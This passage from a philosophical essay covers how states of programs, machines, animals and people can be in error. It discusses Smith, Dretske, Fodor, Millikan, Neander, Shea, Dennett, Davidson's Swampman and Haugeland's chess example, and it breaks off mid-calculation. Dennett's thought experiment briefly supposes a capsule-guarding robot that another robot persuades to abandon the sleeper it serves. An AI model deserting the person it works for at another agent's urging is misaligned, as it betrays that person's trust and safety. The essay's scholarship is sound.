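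The comparison is fair only if someone can produce the theory. Newton's mechanics lets an engineer calculate whether an arch will stand, and Smith has nothing comparable to offer programmers, since he never built 4-Lisp. He can advise them to write down how a program's labels correspond to the world. That is useful, and database designers already do some of it, for instance by forbidding two records from having the same identifier. But such a rule also operates on labels, so it cannot discover that a student number and a personnel number belong to the same man.

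*The Computational Claim on Mind* says that if you write the syntax of a language on one piece of paper and its semantics on another, you have two pieces of paper with syntax on them. The same problem applies to any such remedy. For example, a file that lists which label stands for which university adds more labels. The file may help a person find the mistake, but it also has to match the universities, and it may not.

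### What the designers fix

The same lecture notes describe an electronic fuel-injection system, which measures conditions in a car's engine and controls how much fuel goes in. An electrician can explain the circuit in terms of voltages alone. But engineers usually say that one voltage represents how far the throttle is open and another represents the load on the engine, and they use these descriptions to explain why the circuit is designed as it is. *The Computational Claim on Mind* treats the system as a borderline case of computing. Because the system is simple, it is easy to see how much people have to decide before one of its voltages can be wrong.

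Designers have to choose what a signal is about. The voltage from a throttle sensor depends on the position of the throttle, but it may also depend on the temperature of the sensor and the condition of the wiring. The voltage could be about any of these causes. It is about the throttle because engineers put the sensor there to measure the throttle. If heat raises the voltage a little, they call the change an error in the throttle reading, though the same change might have been an accurate reading of the heat if they had put the sensor there to measure temperature.

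Designers also choose the encoding. Half a volt might mean that the throttle is closed and four and a half volts that it is fully open, but a different manufacturer could reverse the scale. Two parts of a system that exchange a signal must use the same encoding, and their encodings can differ even when each part works perfectly. Smith cites a confusion of units in the Hubble Space Telescope, but the better-known case is the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999. One program gave the effect of the spacecraft's thrusters in pound-force seconds. The figures were correct in that unit, but the navigators' software read them as newton-seconds, which are less than a quarter as large.

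Even if every reading is accurate, someone has to choose the system's goal, such as saving fuel, reducing pollution or giving the driver more power, and decide how far it may sacrifice one for another. A fuel mixture that is right for a racing car may be wrong for a taxi with the same engine and throttle position. The goal also determines how accurate a reading needs to be, since an error of one per cent might matter in a laboratory but not on the road. Designers often express a goal as a rule, but they can also set one by training a program on examples.

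Finally, people decide what to repair when something fails. If the engine runs badly, a mechanic may find that the sensor has slipped and registers a half-open throttle as closed. She moves the sensor, because its reading is supposed to match the throttle. If the sensor is accurate but the engine gets too little fuel, she changes the setting that relates throttle position to fuel. If the sensor and the setting are both as the manufacturer intended and the owner simply wants more power, she may change the goal. The circuit behaves according to its voltages in all three cases, and those voltages don't determine which change counts as a repair. Smith therefore places responsibility for a program's errors on the programmers and the institutions in which they work.

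Designers can build part of the repair into the machine. A controller might reject any reading above five volts as impossible, switch to a safe default and turn on a warning light. But people chose the limit, the default and the meaning of the light. A slipped sensor may still give two volts, which is within the limit, and the controller will accept the false reading until a mechanic compares it with the throttle.

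## Whether evolution or learning can set the standard without a designer

A throttle sensor measures the throttle because engineers installed it for that purpose, but a frog's visual system had no designer. When something small and dark moves past a frog, certain cells in that system fire and the frog shoots out its tongue. The object is usually a fly, but if someone tosses a lead pellet past the frog, the same cells fire and the frog swallows the pellet. If this is a mistake, as it is natural to say, then the firing was subject to a standard that no designer set.

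On the simplest theory, a type of state represents all and only the types of thing that cause it. Both flies and pellets cause the firing, so on this theory it means "fly or pellet", and the frog that swallowed the pellet was right. Every other apparent mistake becomes a success in the same way, because whatever triggers the state is part of what it means. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, a disjunction being a statement formed with "or".

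The problem also arises when nobody has made a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Scott, who thinks of his childhood cat because Mick is talking about a childhood dog. Since talk of a dog caused Scott's thought, the simple theory implies that such thoughts are about cats or talk of dogs.

Many philosophers have tried to solve the problem with the idea of biological function. A heart's function is to pump blood, and a heart that can't pump still has that function, which is why we call it defective. On the usual account, hearts have this function because past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping. Hearts also thump, but that isn't their function, because thumping didn't help animals survive. If a similar history could give a state in a frog's brain a function involving flies, the state could fail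 at that function even though nobody designed it. Such theories are called teleological, or teleosemantic. According to Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, they explain error better than other naturalistic theories, but they are controversial because they make an organism's present thoughts depend on its history.

### The function of indicating

Fred Dretske began with the sense in which smoke is a sign of fire. In his strict version, R indicates C if

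P(C | R) = 1

provided that certain background conditions hold. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if, in that neighbourhood, it never rings otherwise. Dretske imagined people making doorbells out of nuts, so that squirrels began to ring them. After that, a ring would no longer indicate a visitor. Indication therefore cannot be false, since a bell that squirrels might be ringing does not indicate a visitor at all. Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A state can have that function and still occur when the thing is absent.

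He thought learning could supply the function. Suppose a young bird has an internal state that occurs whenever it sees a yellow-and-black insect, and that all such insects where it lives are wasps. It eats one, gets stung, and from then on the state makes it back away. Learning has given the state a function because the state indicated wasps. If harmless hoverflies later arrive and the bird backs away from one, its state misrepresents the hoverfly as a wasp.

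Dretske saw a difficulty in this and illustrated it with marine bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and steer them down to the oxygen-free sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up towards the surface and die. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free water, they have indicated wrongly, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly. The bacteria's ancestors found the right water by following the field, so their history supports both descriptions.

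Giving the bacteria a second detector, such as a light sensor, would not help, because the state could then mean "magnetic north or reduced light". Dretske answered that some creatures can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. There is then no fixed list of nearby signs for the state to mean, and all the signs lead to the same distal thing.

Barry Loewer pointed out that learning ends at death, when the list is complete after all. Fodor asked when the learning period ends. A hoverfly that appears during the bird's training helps determine what the state means, whereas one that appears a day later makes the state false, yet nothing in the bird distinguishes the two cases. Fodor also doubted that animals often learn from signs that are perfectly reliable throughout training, as the strict definition requires.

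Dretske's answer also excludes anything an animal represents without having learned to. At first he accepted this and denied that concepts could be innate. He later dropped learning as a requirement for having content, but kept it for content that explains behaviour. This change reopened the question of what the bacteria's magnets indicate.

### Which connection depends on which

Fodor wanted an account of error that did not mention evolution or purposes. In his example, someone sees a cow, takes it for a horse and says "horse". Both horses and cows can cause him to say the word, but Fodor thought the two connections were unequal. The cow made him say "horse" only because "horse" was already connected with horses. If he learned to recognise cows, horses would still make him say it. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. Applied to the frog, it gives two claims:

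- If flies did not trigger the cells, pellets would not trigger them either.
- If pellets did not trigger the cells, flies still would.

If both are true, the firing means "fly", and firing in response to a pellet is an error. The account depends only on what would trigger the cells in various circumstances, so a creature's ancestry doesn't matter.

Flies and pellets trigger the frog's cells in exactly the same way, by being small, dark and moving, so the simplest change that would stop the cells from responding to pellets would also stop them from responding to flies. It is as easy to imagine a frog that responds to pellets and ignores flies as one that does the reverse. Neither response seems to depend on the other, and both depend on the cells' sensitivity to small, dark, moving things. So the theory seems to imply that the firing means "small, dark, moving thing", and that the frog was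 right about the pellet.

People can learn to tell cows from horses, so the second claim is more plausible for them. But Daniel Dennett asked how Fodor could show that his word "horse" meant horses and not "horses or other four-legged animals that look like them". If it had the second meaning, the word would correctly apply to a sufficiently horse-like cow. We expect the speaker to withdraw the word when he sees the udder because we already assume that he was talking about horses.

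Fodor's theory may not avoid functions either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his theory concerns an "intact" perceiver and thinker, which presumably means someone whose senses and mind are working properly. If "properly" means doing what natural selection favoured them for doing, the theory still depends on evolution.

### What the users of a signal need

Ruth Millikan starts with what a creature does with a representation. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive for cover. Diving has helped beavers survive only when there was danger, and those occasions explain why beavers still dive at the sound. On Millikan's theory, the slap therefore means danger, so a slap set off by a falling branch is a false alarm.

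Such a signal can be unreliable. If nine slaps in ten are false alarms, the probability of danger given a slap is 0.1, so the slap does not indicate danger in Dretske's strict sense. It still means danger in Millikan's sense, provided that the accurate alarms have saved enough beavers to explain why beavers still respond to slaps.

In a frog, the system that catches prey uses the signal. Past systems of this kind helped frogs only when there was food where the tongue landed, so Millikan says that the signal means "frog food". On this account, the frog was wrong about the pellet because a pellet is not food. In the payroll office, the accountant's needs help determine when a record is correct. Millikan gives the accountant's role to the prey-catching system, although it has no understanding of its needs.

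But the frog also needed gravity and oxygen. Millikan excludes these because, unlike the presence of food, they do not vary with the firing. Other conditions do vary. A fly may carry an infection, or a crow may be standing nearby, and snapping on those occasions can leave the frog worse off. Critics have argued that the firing should then mean something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby", which seems far too detailed for a frog to represent.

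Paul Pietroski makes a related objection using imaginary creatures called kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an internal state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to see the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the kimu on the hill survive. The state has helped them only by leading them away from snorf, so on Millikan's theory it means that there are fewer snorf this way. Pietroski thinks it plainly means red. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would walk up to it, and they might not recognise a snorf if they met one.

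Millikan accepts the consequence. She asks how else an animal could represent something as food, since it cannot see that a thing is nutritious. Karen Neander instead says that a state's content depends on what the system producing it was selected to respond to. No frog's eye has ever responded to nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured that response. On her account, the frog's state means something small, dark and moving, and the kimu's state means red. The frog's visual system therefore represented the pellet correctly. A visual system can still misrepresent things, as when a brain-damaged frog snaps at the experimenter's hand.

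Neander also has a way to decide whether the frog's state represents the fly or the light that the fly reflects into the frog's eye. Frogs respond to the light as a means of responding to the thing that reflects it, and not the other way round, so the state represents the thing. Peter Schulte has extended her theory by emphasising perceptual constancy, as when a sheet of paper looks white in both sun and shade although the light from it changes. A forthcoming paper by Lance Balthazar, listed on PhilArchive, raises challenges for this approach from colour constancy and the chemistry of colour.

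### When history supports more than one function

Millikan and Neander can agree about the history of the frog's ancestors and still disagree about whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it. Fodor took such cases to show that functions are too indeterminate to fix meanings. If flies and small, dark, moving things always occurred together in the frog's natural habitat, snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other.

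The usual reply distinguishes what a trait was selected for from what came with it, as the heart's thumping came with its pumping. This distinction works for the heart but not for the frog, because frogs got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things, so both the detecting and the feeding contributed to their survival. In Neander's example, a gene alters an antelope's haemoglobin. Its blood takes up more oxygen, so the antelope can move to higher ground, where it finds richer pasture, resists disease better and has more offspring. Each of these effects helped to preserve the gene, and the history of selection doesn't determine which one is the gene's real function.

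A mechanic who wonders whether a voltage stands for the throttle or the load can consult the manufacturer's drawings, but an antelope has no designer whose drawings could settle what its internal states stand for. One can accept this indeterminacy for simple creatures, as David Papineau does for those that lack separate beliefs and desires. Perhaps nothing settles whether a frog's state is about food or about dark specks, and biologists can use whichever description suits their question. This is harder to accept for people, who can believe that something is a dark speck while doubting that it is food.

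### Feedback and staying alive

Natural selection is slow, and much of what people represent was unknown to their ancestors. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea adds two faster processes. He starts with outcomes that a system produces robustly, meaning from a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. Someone reaching for a cup will usually get hold of it even if it slides a little. Such an outcome is a function of the system if producing it in the past helps to explain why the system still produces it. The explanation can be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's contribution to keeping the individual alive.

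Suppose someone puts on glasses that shift everything she sees to the left, and tries to throw balls into a bucket. She misses at first, but hits it after some practice. Feedback has preserved the movements that worked, so they have the function of getting the ball into the bucket, even though none of her ancestors wore such glasses. Survival can also preserve a behavior. An animal that finds shelter during a storm may learn nothing and leave no offspring, but it still seeks shelter the next day partly because finding shelter kept it alive.

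Shea then determines what an internal state represents by asking how the system produces the outcome. The thrower's brain contains states that correlate with many things, including the light on her retina and the position of the bucket. A state represents the bucket's position if its correlation with that position explains how she gets the ball in. An error in how that state represents the position can also explain a miss.

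This gives Shea more to base a standard on than ancestry does, but feedback can preserve mistakes too. Suppose a child's parents praise her whenever she calls a whale a fish, and she keeps using the word that way because of the praise. If her word's function is to earn praise, then it seems to mean "fish or whale", and she was right. To say that she is wrong about whales, we have to look beyond her parents' feedback, perhaps to how other people use the word. The thrower is a clearer case because the bucket's position, not another person's opinion, determines whether the ball goes in.

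### The coin machine and its designers

Dennett argued that people's thoughts have no more secure a meaning than the states of a machine. His example was a drinks machine moved from the United States to Panama, which he called a "two-bitser", after American slang for a quarter. A good slug triggers the machine as reliably as a quarter does, so it has its own disjunction problem, which the purposes of its designers and owners solve.

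Dennett asks what happens when the machine accepts its first quarter-balboa in Panama. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise selected the machine because it can detect quarter-balboas, the machine gets its first one right. If it arrived by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, although the machine may acquire a new function as soon as someone sees that it is useful. Dennett imagines that the machine has a counter, already past 1.4 million coins, which nobody resets for the journey. The old total would record the machine's past, but he does not think it would reveal a deeper fact about what the machine's state now means.

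Few philosophers would object to this account of drinks machines, but Dennett also applies it to a man called Jones, who looks out of a window and thinks he sees a horse. On another planet there are "schmorses", which only a trained biologist with special equipment can distinguish from horses. If someone secretly moved Jones there and showed him a schmorse, would he mistakenly think that it was a horse, or correctly think that it was a schmorse? Fodor, Dretske and Searle would expect his mental state to have a definite meaning, even if nobody could find out what it was, whereas Dennett thinks it need not have one.

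He supports this with a story about a robot. Suppose you want to be alive in 2401, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until then. You build a robot to carry and protect the capsule for four centuries. Since you will be asleep, the robot must find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. It may have to bargain with other people's robots, and one of them might persuade it to abandon you. If no artefact can have more than derived intentionality, all the robot's plans have only the meaning they get from its task of protecting you.

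Dennett then compares people to the robot, drawing on the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as survival machines for their genes. We can ignore our genes' interests, as the robot can ignore yours, but we exist because bodies like ours helped genes to survive. So if the robot's meanings are derived because a process designed it for another's benefit, ours are derived too. Dennett concludes that human meaning derives from natural selection.

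"Derived" seems to have changed its sense here. A blue line on a map is about a river because walkers and cartographers can think about rivers. Natural selection cannot think about anything, so it cannot pass on intentionality in this way. Dennett agrees that it has no foresight and represents nothing, but he holds that it still produces things for reasons. Hearts exist because they pump, and this would be true even if nobody had ever noticed it. He says that natural selection deserves to be called the original source of intentionality if anything does. One could equally call human intentionality original because it does not come from anyone else's thoughts, and the disagreement would then be partly about what "original" means.

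Dennett claims that nothing beyond functions settles what people mean. He imagines a tribe who use the word "glug" for an explosive gas in their marshes. The only glug they have met is methane, but there are several similar gases. If a visitor shows them acetylene and they call it glug, Dennett thinks there may be no answer to whether they are mistaken. They will have to decide what to call glug once they learn some chemistry. This is plausible for "glug" but harder to accept about one's own thoughts, since most people feel sure they know what they mean by "plus".

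If Dennett is right, designers' standards and evolved standards are more alike than they seemed. The franchise holder gave the machine a standard by choosing it for a job, and the frog got one because its ancestors' eyes helped them survive. Even a designer's intention does not always settle what a thing is for. Dennett mentions a person who tries to make a pocket watch and produces something useless as a watch but excellent as a paperweight. Its purpose then depends partly on how people use it.

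The franchise holder can give the machine a new standard overnight and tell the mechanic what it is, whereas the frog's standard changes over generations and nobody announces it. A mechanic who finds a slipped sensor corrects the machine by moving that sensor. When a frog's eyes misfire too often, it may starve or leave fewer offspring, and later generations may have better eyes, though nobody has corrected that frog. The frog's state can be wrong without a designer, but that does not mean the frog treats the world as an authority over what it represents. The philosopher Mark Bickhard objects to theories of this kind because they allow a system to be wrong without being able to detect its own error.

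Learning comes closer than evolution to deference by the system itself, because the stung bird changes its own responses. Dretske told Dennett that engineers could build an artefact that acquired original intentionality by learning, though it could not have any when they finished it. Dennett replied that if a few weeks of trial and error can give a state its meaning, so can millions of years of it. This is a good reply about where a standard comes from, but a creature that can revise its own states still differs from one whose states can be revised only in its descendants.

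### A duplicate without a history

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that particles in a swamp come together by chance to form an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and talks to his friends, who notice nothing odd. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. According to the theories that base functions on history, his heart does not have the function of pumping and his brain states have no content. When he says there is a chair in front of him, he says nothing true or false. Davidson, whose own theory also made thought depend on history, accepted such a result, but many philosophers find it incredible.

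Some of Swampman's limitations would exist on almost any theory. He cannot remember Davidson's wedding, because he wasn't there, and if he thinks he is returning to his own house he is wrong. Followers of Putnam may doubt that Swampman's word "water" refers to H2O before he has had anything to do with water. It is harder to accept that he cannot think about the chair, since he is looking straight at it.

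Dretske tried to weaken the intuition about Swampman by imagining a car. Suppose a storm in a junkyard assembles a copy of his old Toyota Tercel, identical except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" does not move with the amount of petrol in the "tank". Dretske thinks there is nothing the gauge has failed to do, because nobody designed it to measure petrol, even though we want to say that it is broken. If that intuition is wrong, the one about Swampman may be wrong too.

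Millikan and Neander also reply by comparing thought to water. On Putnam's view, water is H2O, and a different substance that looks and tastes the same is not water. Thought may likewise turn out to have a hidden nature, but one that lies in its history, so we cannot observe it in a single moment. Biologists already use some historical concepts, such as offspring. An animal that formed by chance in a swamp would not be any animal's offspring, however closely it resembled a family of rabbits.

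The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why consciousness makes the reply harder to accept. If experience depends only on a person's present physical state, Swampman has the same experiences as Davidson. When he looks at a ripe tomato, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and this experience appears to be about something. Dretske avoids this problem by denying that Swampman is conscious, which is a lot to accept for the sake of a theory of meaning.

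A chance duplicate of the payroll computer gives the opposite intuition. If the swamp produced a machine containing the figure 5,000, hardly anyone would say that it recorded a particular employee's salary, because no clerk entered the figure and no firm relies on it. Unlike the machine, Swampman might go on to reach for the chair, find that it is only painted on a wall, and change his mind. On Shea's account, he could begin to acquire functions as soon as feedback or survival had preserved some of his behaviour. It is still odd to say that he had nothing to be wrong about when he first reached for the chair.

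### Fitness and truth

Smith rejected attempts to explain norms by evolutionary fitness and adaptability, which he said had become common in theoretical biology. He thought it was probably impossible to define normativity in non-normative terms. He said this in a footnote and did not argue for it there, but one can see why fitness might seem the wrong source for a norm of truth.

Evolution can favour a signal that is nearly always false. Many animals have cells that respond to patterns with a vertical line of symmetry. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that, before there were buildings, almost the only such patterns in nature were other animals facing the viewer. In a fish, the cells' response therefore means roughly that something is looking at it, and the fish prepares to flee. Suppose that fleeing uses one unit of energy and that staying near a predator loses the fish the equivalent of 1,000.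 Even if the signal is wrong 99 times in 100, staying loses an average of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units, so fleeing is better.

This does not refute Millikan's theory, though it would refute one that called a state correct whenever producing it was good for the animal. On her view, the alarm is correct only when another animal is there, because only then does responding to it bring the benefit that explains why the response exists. So she can say that the fish benefits from having an alarm that is usually wrong.

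A belief that helps people whether or not it is true creates more difficulty. Suppose sick people tend to overestimate their chances of recovery because optimism keeps them eating and moving. The belief "I will recover" then does its job even in someone who dies. We could not work out what would make this belief true by looking only at how it has helped people. A defender of teleosemantics can reply that the belief gets its truth condition from its parts, such as the concept of recovery, which people also use in beliefs whose usefulness depends on their truth. This reply requires a theory of how simple concepts combine, which some versions of teleosemantics try to provide.

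Numbers are more difficult again. Adding small numbers correctly has surely helped people, for instance in counting animals or sharing food. But following Saul Kripke, we can invent an operation that agrees with addition up to some enormous number N:

x ⊕ y = x + y if x and y are both less than N

x ⊕ y = 5 otherwise

Suppose an operation gives the same results as addition for numbers smaller than N, but different results for numbers of N or more. If nobody has ever added numbers as large as N, addition and this operation have brought people the same benefits, so past success does not show which of them "plus" stands for. The way people add may help, since someone who adds column by column can apply the same steps to a longer numeral. But people also get tired and make mistakes with long numerals, so we still need to know which of their answers are mistakes.

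The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls sophisticated concepts the most serious problem for these theories. Selection could hardly have favoured a state for occurring when quarks were present, since quarks are everywhere, and tomorrow has not yet affected anyone. Millikan replies with the example of the octopus, which has a mechanism for matching its skin to its surroundings. On an unfamiliar seabed it may produce a pattern that no octopus has ever displayed, but the pattern still has the function of matching that seabed. Likewise, evolution may have given people learning mechanisms that produce concepts with new functions. It is roughly clear how this would work for faces and animals. No one has yet shown in detail how it would work for quarks or democracy, though rival naturalistic theories have the same gap.

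Smith's objection may also be about what a norm is. Defenders of teleosemantics usually say that the norms they derive from functions are descriptive. For example, a gland that fails to secrete a hormone is malfunctioning, but this doesn't imply that anyone ought to do anything. Smith's norms concern what is worth striving for. Both views can be right, because evolution might determine what would make the fish's alarm true without giving the fish any reason to care whether it is true. Smith thought that norms of truth need something further, involving objectivity and conceiving of the world as a world.

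### Acquiring meaning without intentions

Evolutionary theories also bear on whether a computer that starts with meaningless symbols could come to have meaningful ones. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, presents this as a paradox for the view that the mind is a digital computer. If such a mind computes with symbols that already have meaning, its thinking cannot be how the symbols first acquired meaning, so it must have had some meaningful symbols from the start. If its symbols have no meaning, nothing in it can yet believe, attend to or want anything, so it would have to acquire meaning by a process that involved no belief, attention or desire.

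Müller thinks that no such process could succeed. A use of the word "gold" is causally connected to the metal, but also to jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks. He argues that only a speaker's desire to refer to the metal can select the right connection. He adds that the Chinese Room gives Searle too many advantages over a computer working with meaningless symbols, because Searle understands his English instructions, knows that Chinese is a language and wants to learn it.

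Dretske, Millikan and Shea can accept the condition and hold that something can satisfy it. Neither natural selection nor conditioning requires anyone to intend a meaning, and the three try to show how such processes could single out one cause from many. They can also accept innate meaning, since evolution could give a newborn frog a state about food without the frog having to think to get it. Müller does not discuss natural selection, so his argument neither refutes these theories nor resolves their difficulties over frogs and pellets.

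His appeal to desire also needs explaining, because a desire to refer to gold is already about gold. It cannot be the first thing in a mind to have meaning unless we can say how it came to be about gold. Papineau tries to explain what desires are about without assuming any earlier meaning. In his theory, a desire is for the effect that led selection to favour it, such as getting food. A belief that sends a hungry person to the fridge is true if there is food in the fridge, because only then will acting on it satisfy the desire.

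An ordinary computer program has no history of this kind. When a washing machine displays "End", the word means something to its owner whether or not the message helps the machine survive. A learning program is a less obvious case because feedback preserves some of its states and changes others, and some philosophers have extended these theories to language models for that reason. But someone usually chooses what the feedback rewards. If a company trained a program to recognise ripe tomatoes from photographs that its staff had mislabelled, the training would reward the program for matching the wrong labels, and the company would have to look at the tomatoes to find the mistake.

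## What Haugeland and Smith require of a system that defers on its own

John Haugeland held that a system has thoughts about the world in its own right only if it can notice for itself that something has gone wrong and find out what. A program trained on mislabelled tomatoes, for example, may depend on its company's staff to do this. When someone bites into a tomato that the program called ripe and finds it hard and sour, the staff know that ripe tomatoes are neither, so they check the tomato, the photographs and the labels until they find the mistake.

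Haugeland developed the idea in "Truth and Rule-Following", the last essay in his book *Having Thought* (1998), and explained it with chess. The passages that *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* quotes describe two kinds of skill that a player needs. Her mundane skills let her recognise the pieces, see which squares they occupy and move them. Her constitutive skills let her tell whether what she finds accords with the rules. Haugeland calls the rules constitutive standards because they determine what it is to be a bishop, and so what is possible for bishops. A carved figure on a mantelpiece may look just like a bishop, but moving it along the shelf can't break the rules of chess.

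Suppose White's bishop starts on f1, a light square. Bishops move diagonally, and a diagonal joins squares of one colour, so this bishop can never reach a dark square. Halfway through the game, the player sees it on e3, which is dark. She could see the bishop on any of the sixty-four squares, but the rules allow only thirty-two. Haugeland calls the rest an excluded zone: results that players could recognise if they occurred but that the rules forbid. He thinks every domain of objects needs such a zone. If the rules permitted every result a player could conceive of, no result could show that anything had gone wrong.

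The player now has three findings that cannot all be true of a bishop:

- The piece started the game on f1.
- It has made only legal moves since then.
- It is on e3.

The findings that a piece is a bishop and that it went from f1 to e3 in one move conflict only because of the rule about how bishops move. If the piece were a knight, there would be no conflict, since a knight can make that move. Haugeland says that findings are never incompatible by themselves, and that people need standards to find a conflict among them.

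She would probably look again. Leaning over the board, she may see that the bishop is on e2 and seemed a square further away because she was sitting low. In that case, she discards her first impression. If the bishop really is on e3, perhaps a sleeve pushed it there or her opponent cheated, and she puts it back. But if the pieces in this set kept changing squares, whatever the players did and however carefully they looked, the players would eventually have to give up trying to play chess with them.

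She doubts the glance first because so much else counts against it, including the written record of the moves and both players' memories. Haugeland says the other findings "gang up on" the odd one out. This works only if she holds to the rule, because if she let bishops change colour whenever one seemed to, she would never have a reason to doubt her eyes. Haugeland says that "all 'testing' is a farce" when people revise their skills at the first sign of trouble.

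The rule about bishops does not expose every mistake. It would not have helped her if she had misread e2 as d3, which is also a light square. She would still have been wrong, even if nobody looked again before the game ended. So Haugeland has to count what people's skills would reveal with further use, as well as what they have revealed so far. That is easy to accept for a chessboard, but for the bridge that the flood carried away, it means relying on inspections that nobody made.

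### Why agreement is not enough

Chess can model deference to the world even though people invented its rules, because the players' agreement about how bishops move does not settle where a particular bishop is. Haugeland contrasts this with greetings and dance steps. If everyone in a town greets people by bowing, a visitor can get the greeting wrong, but the whole town cannot, because if they all began to shake hands, that would become the greeting.

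Haugeland thinks a theory of objectivity fails if it cannot allow for everyone being consistently wrong about something. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* describes a person who takes distant cows for deer. Suppose a whole village does this. By the village's norms, a child who points at a distant cow and says "deer" has spoken properly. As with the frog and the pellet, one could say that in this village "deer" means "deer or distant cow". Then a villager walks across the field, keeping the animal in sight, and finds a cow. The two findings conflict only if deer do not turn into cows. If the villagers hold to that, they have to conclude that a remark they all approved of was false.

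This partly fills the gap in Brandom's account, in which no scorekeeper would record a mistake that they all shared. The villagers discover their shared mistake because their own ways of recognising animals produce results that their own standards forbid. Brandom could adopt much of this, but he would have to add that the villagers keep to the standard for deer even when it means they were all wrong.

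Haugeland can accept that people learn standards from one another. *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, which draws its account of rules partly from him and partly from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, emphasizes the social dimension of rules. A chess club can teach a beginner how bishops move, but its members' opinions don't determine whether her bishop is on e2.

### When people have to give up the standards

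In *Authentic intentionality* (2002), Haugeland applied these ideas to computers. He started from the premise that cognition presupposes intentionality. If cognition is computation, as many in cognitive science have held, then computation presupposes intentionality too. So before we can say whether a computer could think, we have to ask what original intentionality requires. Haugeland answered that it requires an ability to take responsibility.

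In an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), Haugeland said that asking how anything can be about anything is ultimately asking how there can be a difference between being right and wrong about things, where the difference depends on those things. Scientists secure that difference by taking risks. They experiment carefully, and their laws fit only some of the conceivable results, so a result can always conflict with a law. Haugeland thought astrology was not credible because astrologers do not take this risk. He also thought that someone who didn't "give a damn" about such conflicts could not be a scientist.

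Haugeland uses "ordinary responsibility" to mean caring whether theory and observation agree and working to remove the conflict when they don't. Astronomers did this in the early nineteenth century, when Uranus wasn't following the path that Newton's laws predicted. They kept the laws and looked for another cause. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that place. If astronomers had dropped Newton's laws as soon as the conflict appeared, they would have had no reason to look there.

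Le Verrier tried the same remedy on Mercury, whose orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's laws allow, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. In 1859 he proposed that there was matter closer to the sun, perhaps another planet, but astronomers never found enough of it. In 1915 Einstein accounted for the difference with general relativity, according to which Newton's law of gravitation is only approximately true. Haugeland thought that scientists also need to be able to face having to give up a whole framework, as they did here. He called this authenticity, a term he borrowed from Martin Heidegger. Astronomers had no rule for when to stop looking for the missing planet, which is partly why Haugeland spoke of responsibility rather than a procedure.

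Haugeland said that original intentionality of the human kind presupposes authenticity "at least sometimes and in some people". The qualification matters because a student who calculates orbits from Newton's laws may never imagine giving them up, yet she is surely thinking about planets. If her thoughts qualify because other people in her community would face a crisis in the theory, then the requirement applies to communities and not to each thinker. A machine that worked among such people might then qualify too. Haugeland could reasonably answer that the student at least cares whether her figures agree with the sky. But that answer makes ordinary caring, rather than readiness for scientific revolutions, the difference between her and the machine.

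*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects that on Haugeland's account the standards can never be mistaken. Haugeland says "to modify or repair the constitutive skills is to change the game itself". This is true of chess, since people who let bishops move straight ahead are playing a different game. It is much less plausible for cats. Putnam imagined that we discover the things we call cats were robots all along. If being an animal is part of the standard for cats, Haugeland has to say there never were any cats. Most people would say there were cats and we had been wrong about them.

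A less exotic case comes from Haugeland's own time at Berkeley. A registrar might take it as a standard that nobody is both a teacher and a student in the same course, and then discover that Haugeland is both. She would conclude that she had been wrong about teachers, not that the course had no teacher or that she had begun to keep a different kind of record. Haugeland could reply that her assumption was an ordinary belief, not a constitutive standard. But then we need a way to tell the two apart, and in 1859 it would have been hard to say whether Newton's law of gravitation was a belief or a standard.

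The dispute affects how much authority the world has over people's standards. In Haugeland's account, objects can force people to abandon a set of standards by making it unworkable, but cannot show that the standards were false. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* proposes instead that people trying to understand nature are trying to learn the rules of a game they have been playing all along, and may have got some of the rules wrong. This is closer to what Smith means by deference. Haugeland could accept it and keep the main part of his argument, that people must not revise their standards too readily.

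### Smith's conditions for judgment

Smith took a good deal from Haugeland, including the phrase about giving a damn. Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence* lists Smith's own conditions for judgment. A system with judgment has to direct its thinking at the world itself, not just at the representations it takes as inputs. It has to distinguish appearance from reality and defer to reality. It has to have something at stake, face real threats, and care about what it is thinking about. It also has to be committed to the world as a single whole, into which anything it takes to exist must fit. Finally, it has to hold its registration, or way of dividing up the world, to account, so that it can replace it if it fails.

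Smith imagines that a cup of coffee in front of him seems to leap two inches into the air. He would not believe it, and would suspect instead that he had blinked without noticing, that someone had jostled the desk, that there was an earthquake, or that what he had just drunk wasn't coffee. Cups do not leap by themselves, so he would treat the apparent leap as evidence that he had made a mistake, and try to correct it. If he found no such mistake, he would have to consider whether his registration was at fault.

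Smith's reasoning about the cup resembles that of a chess player who sees her bishop on the wrong colour, but it has a wider scope. She can put the chess set away if she can't make sense of it. Smith can't put the world away, so he has to fit the cup into the same world as the desk, the coffee and his own eyes.

A program can do part of this already. Suppose it assigns a probability of one in a trillion to a cup's leaping by itself at any given moment, and one in ten thousand to someone's jostling the desk. Suppose also that jostling makes a cup seem to leap one time in a hundred, while a real leap always looks like one. Once the camera has registered a leap, Bayes' theorem gives the odds in favour of jostling:

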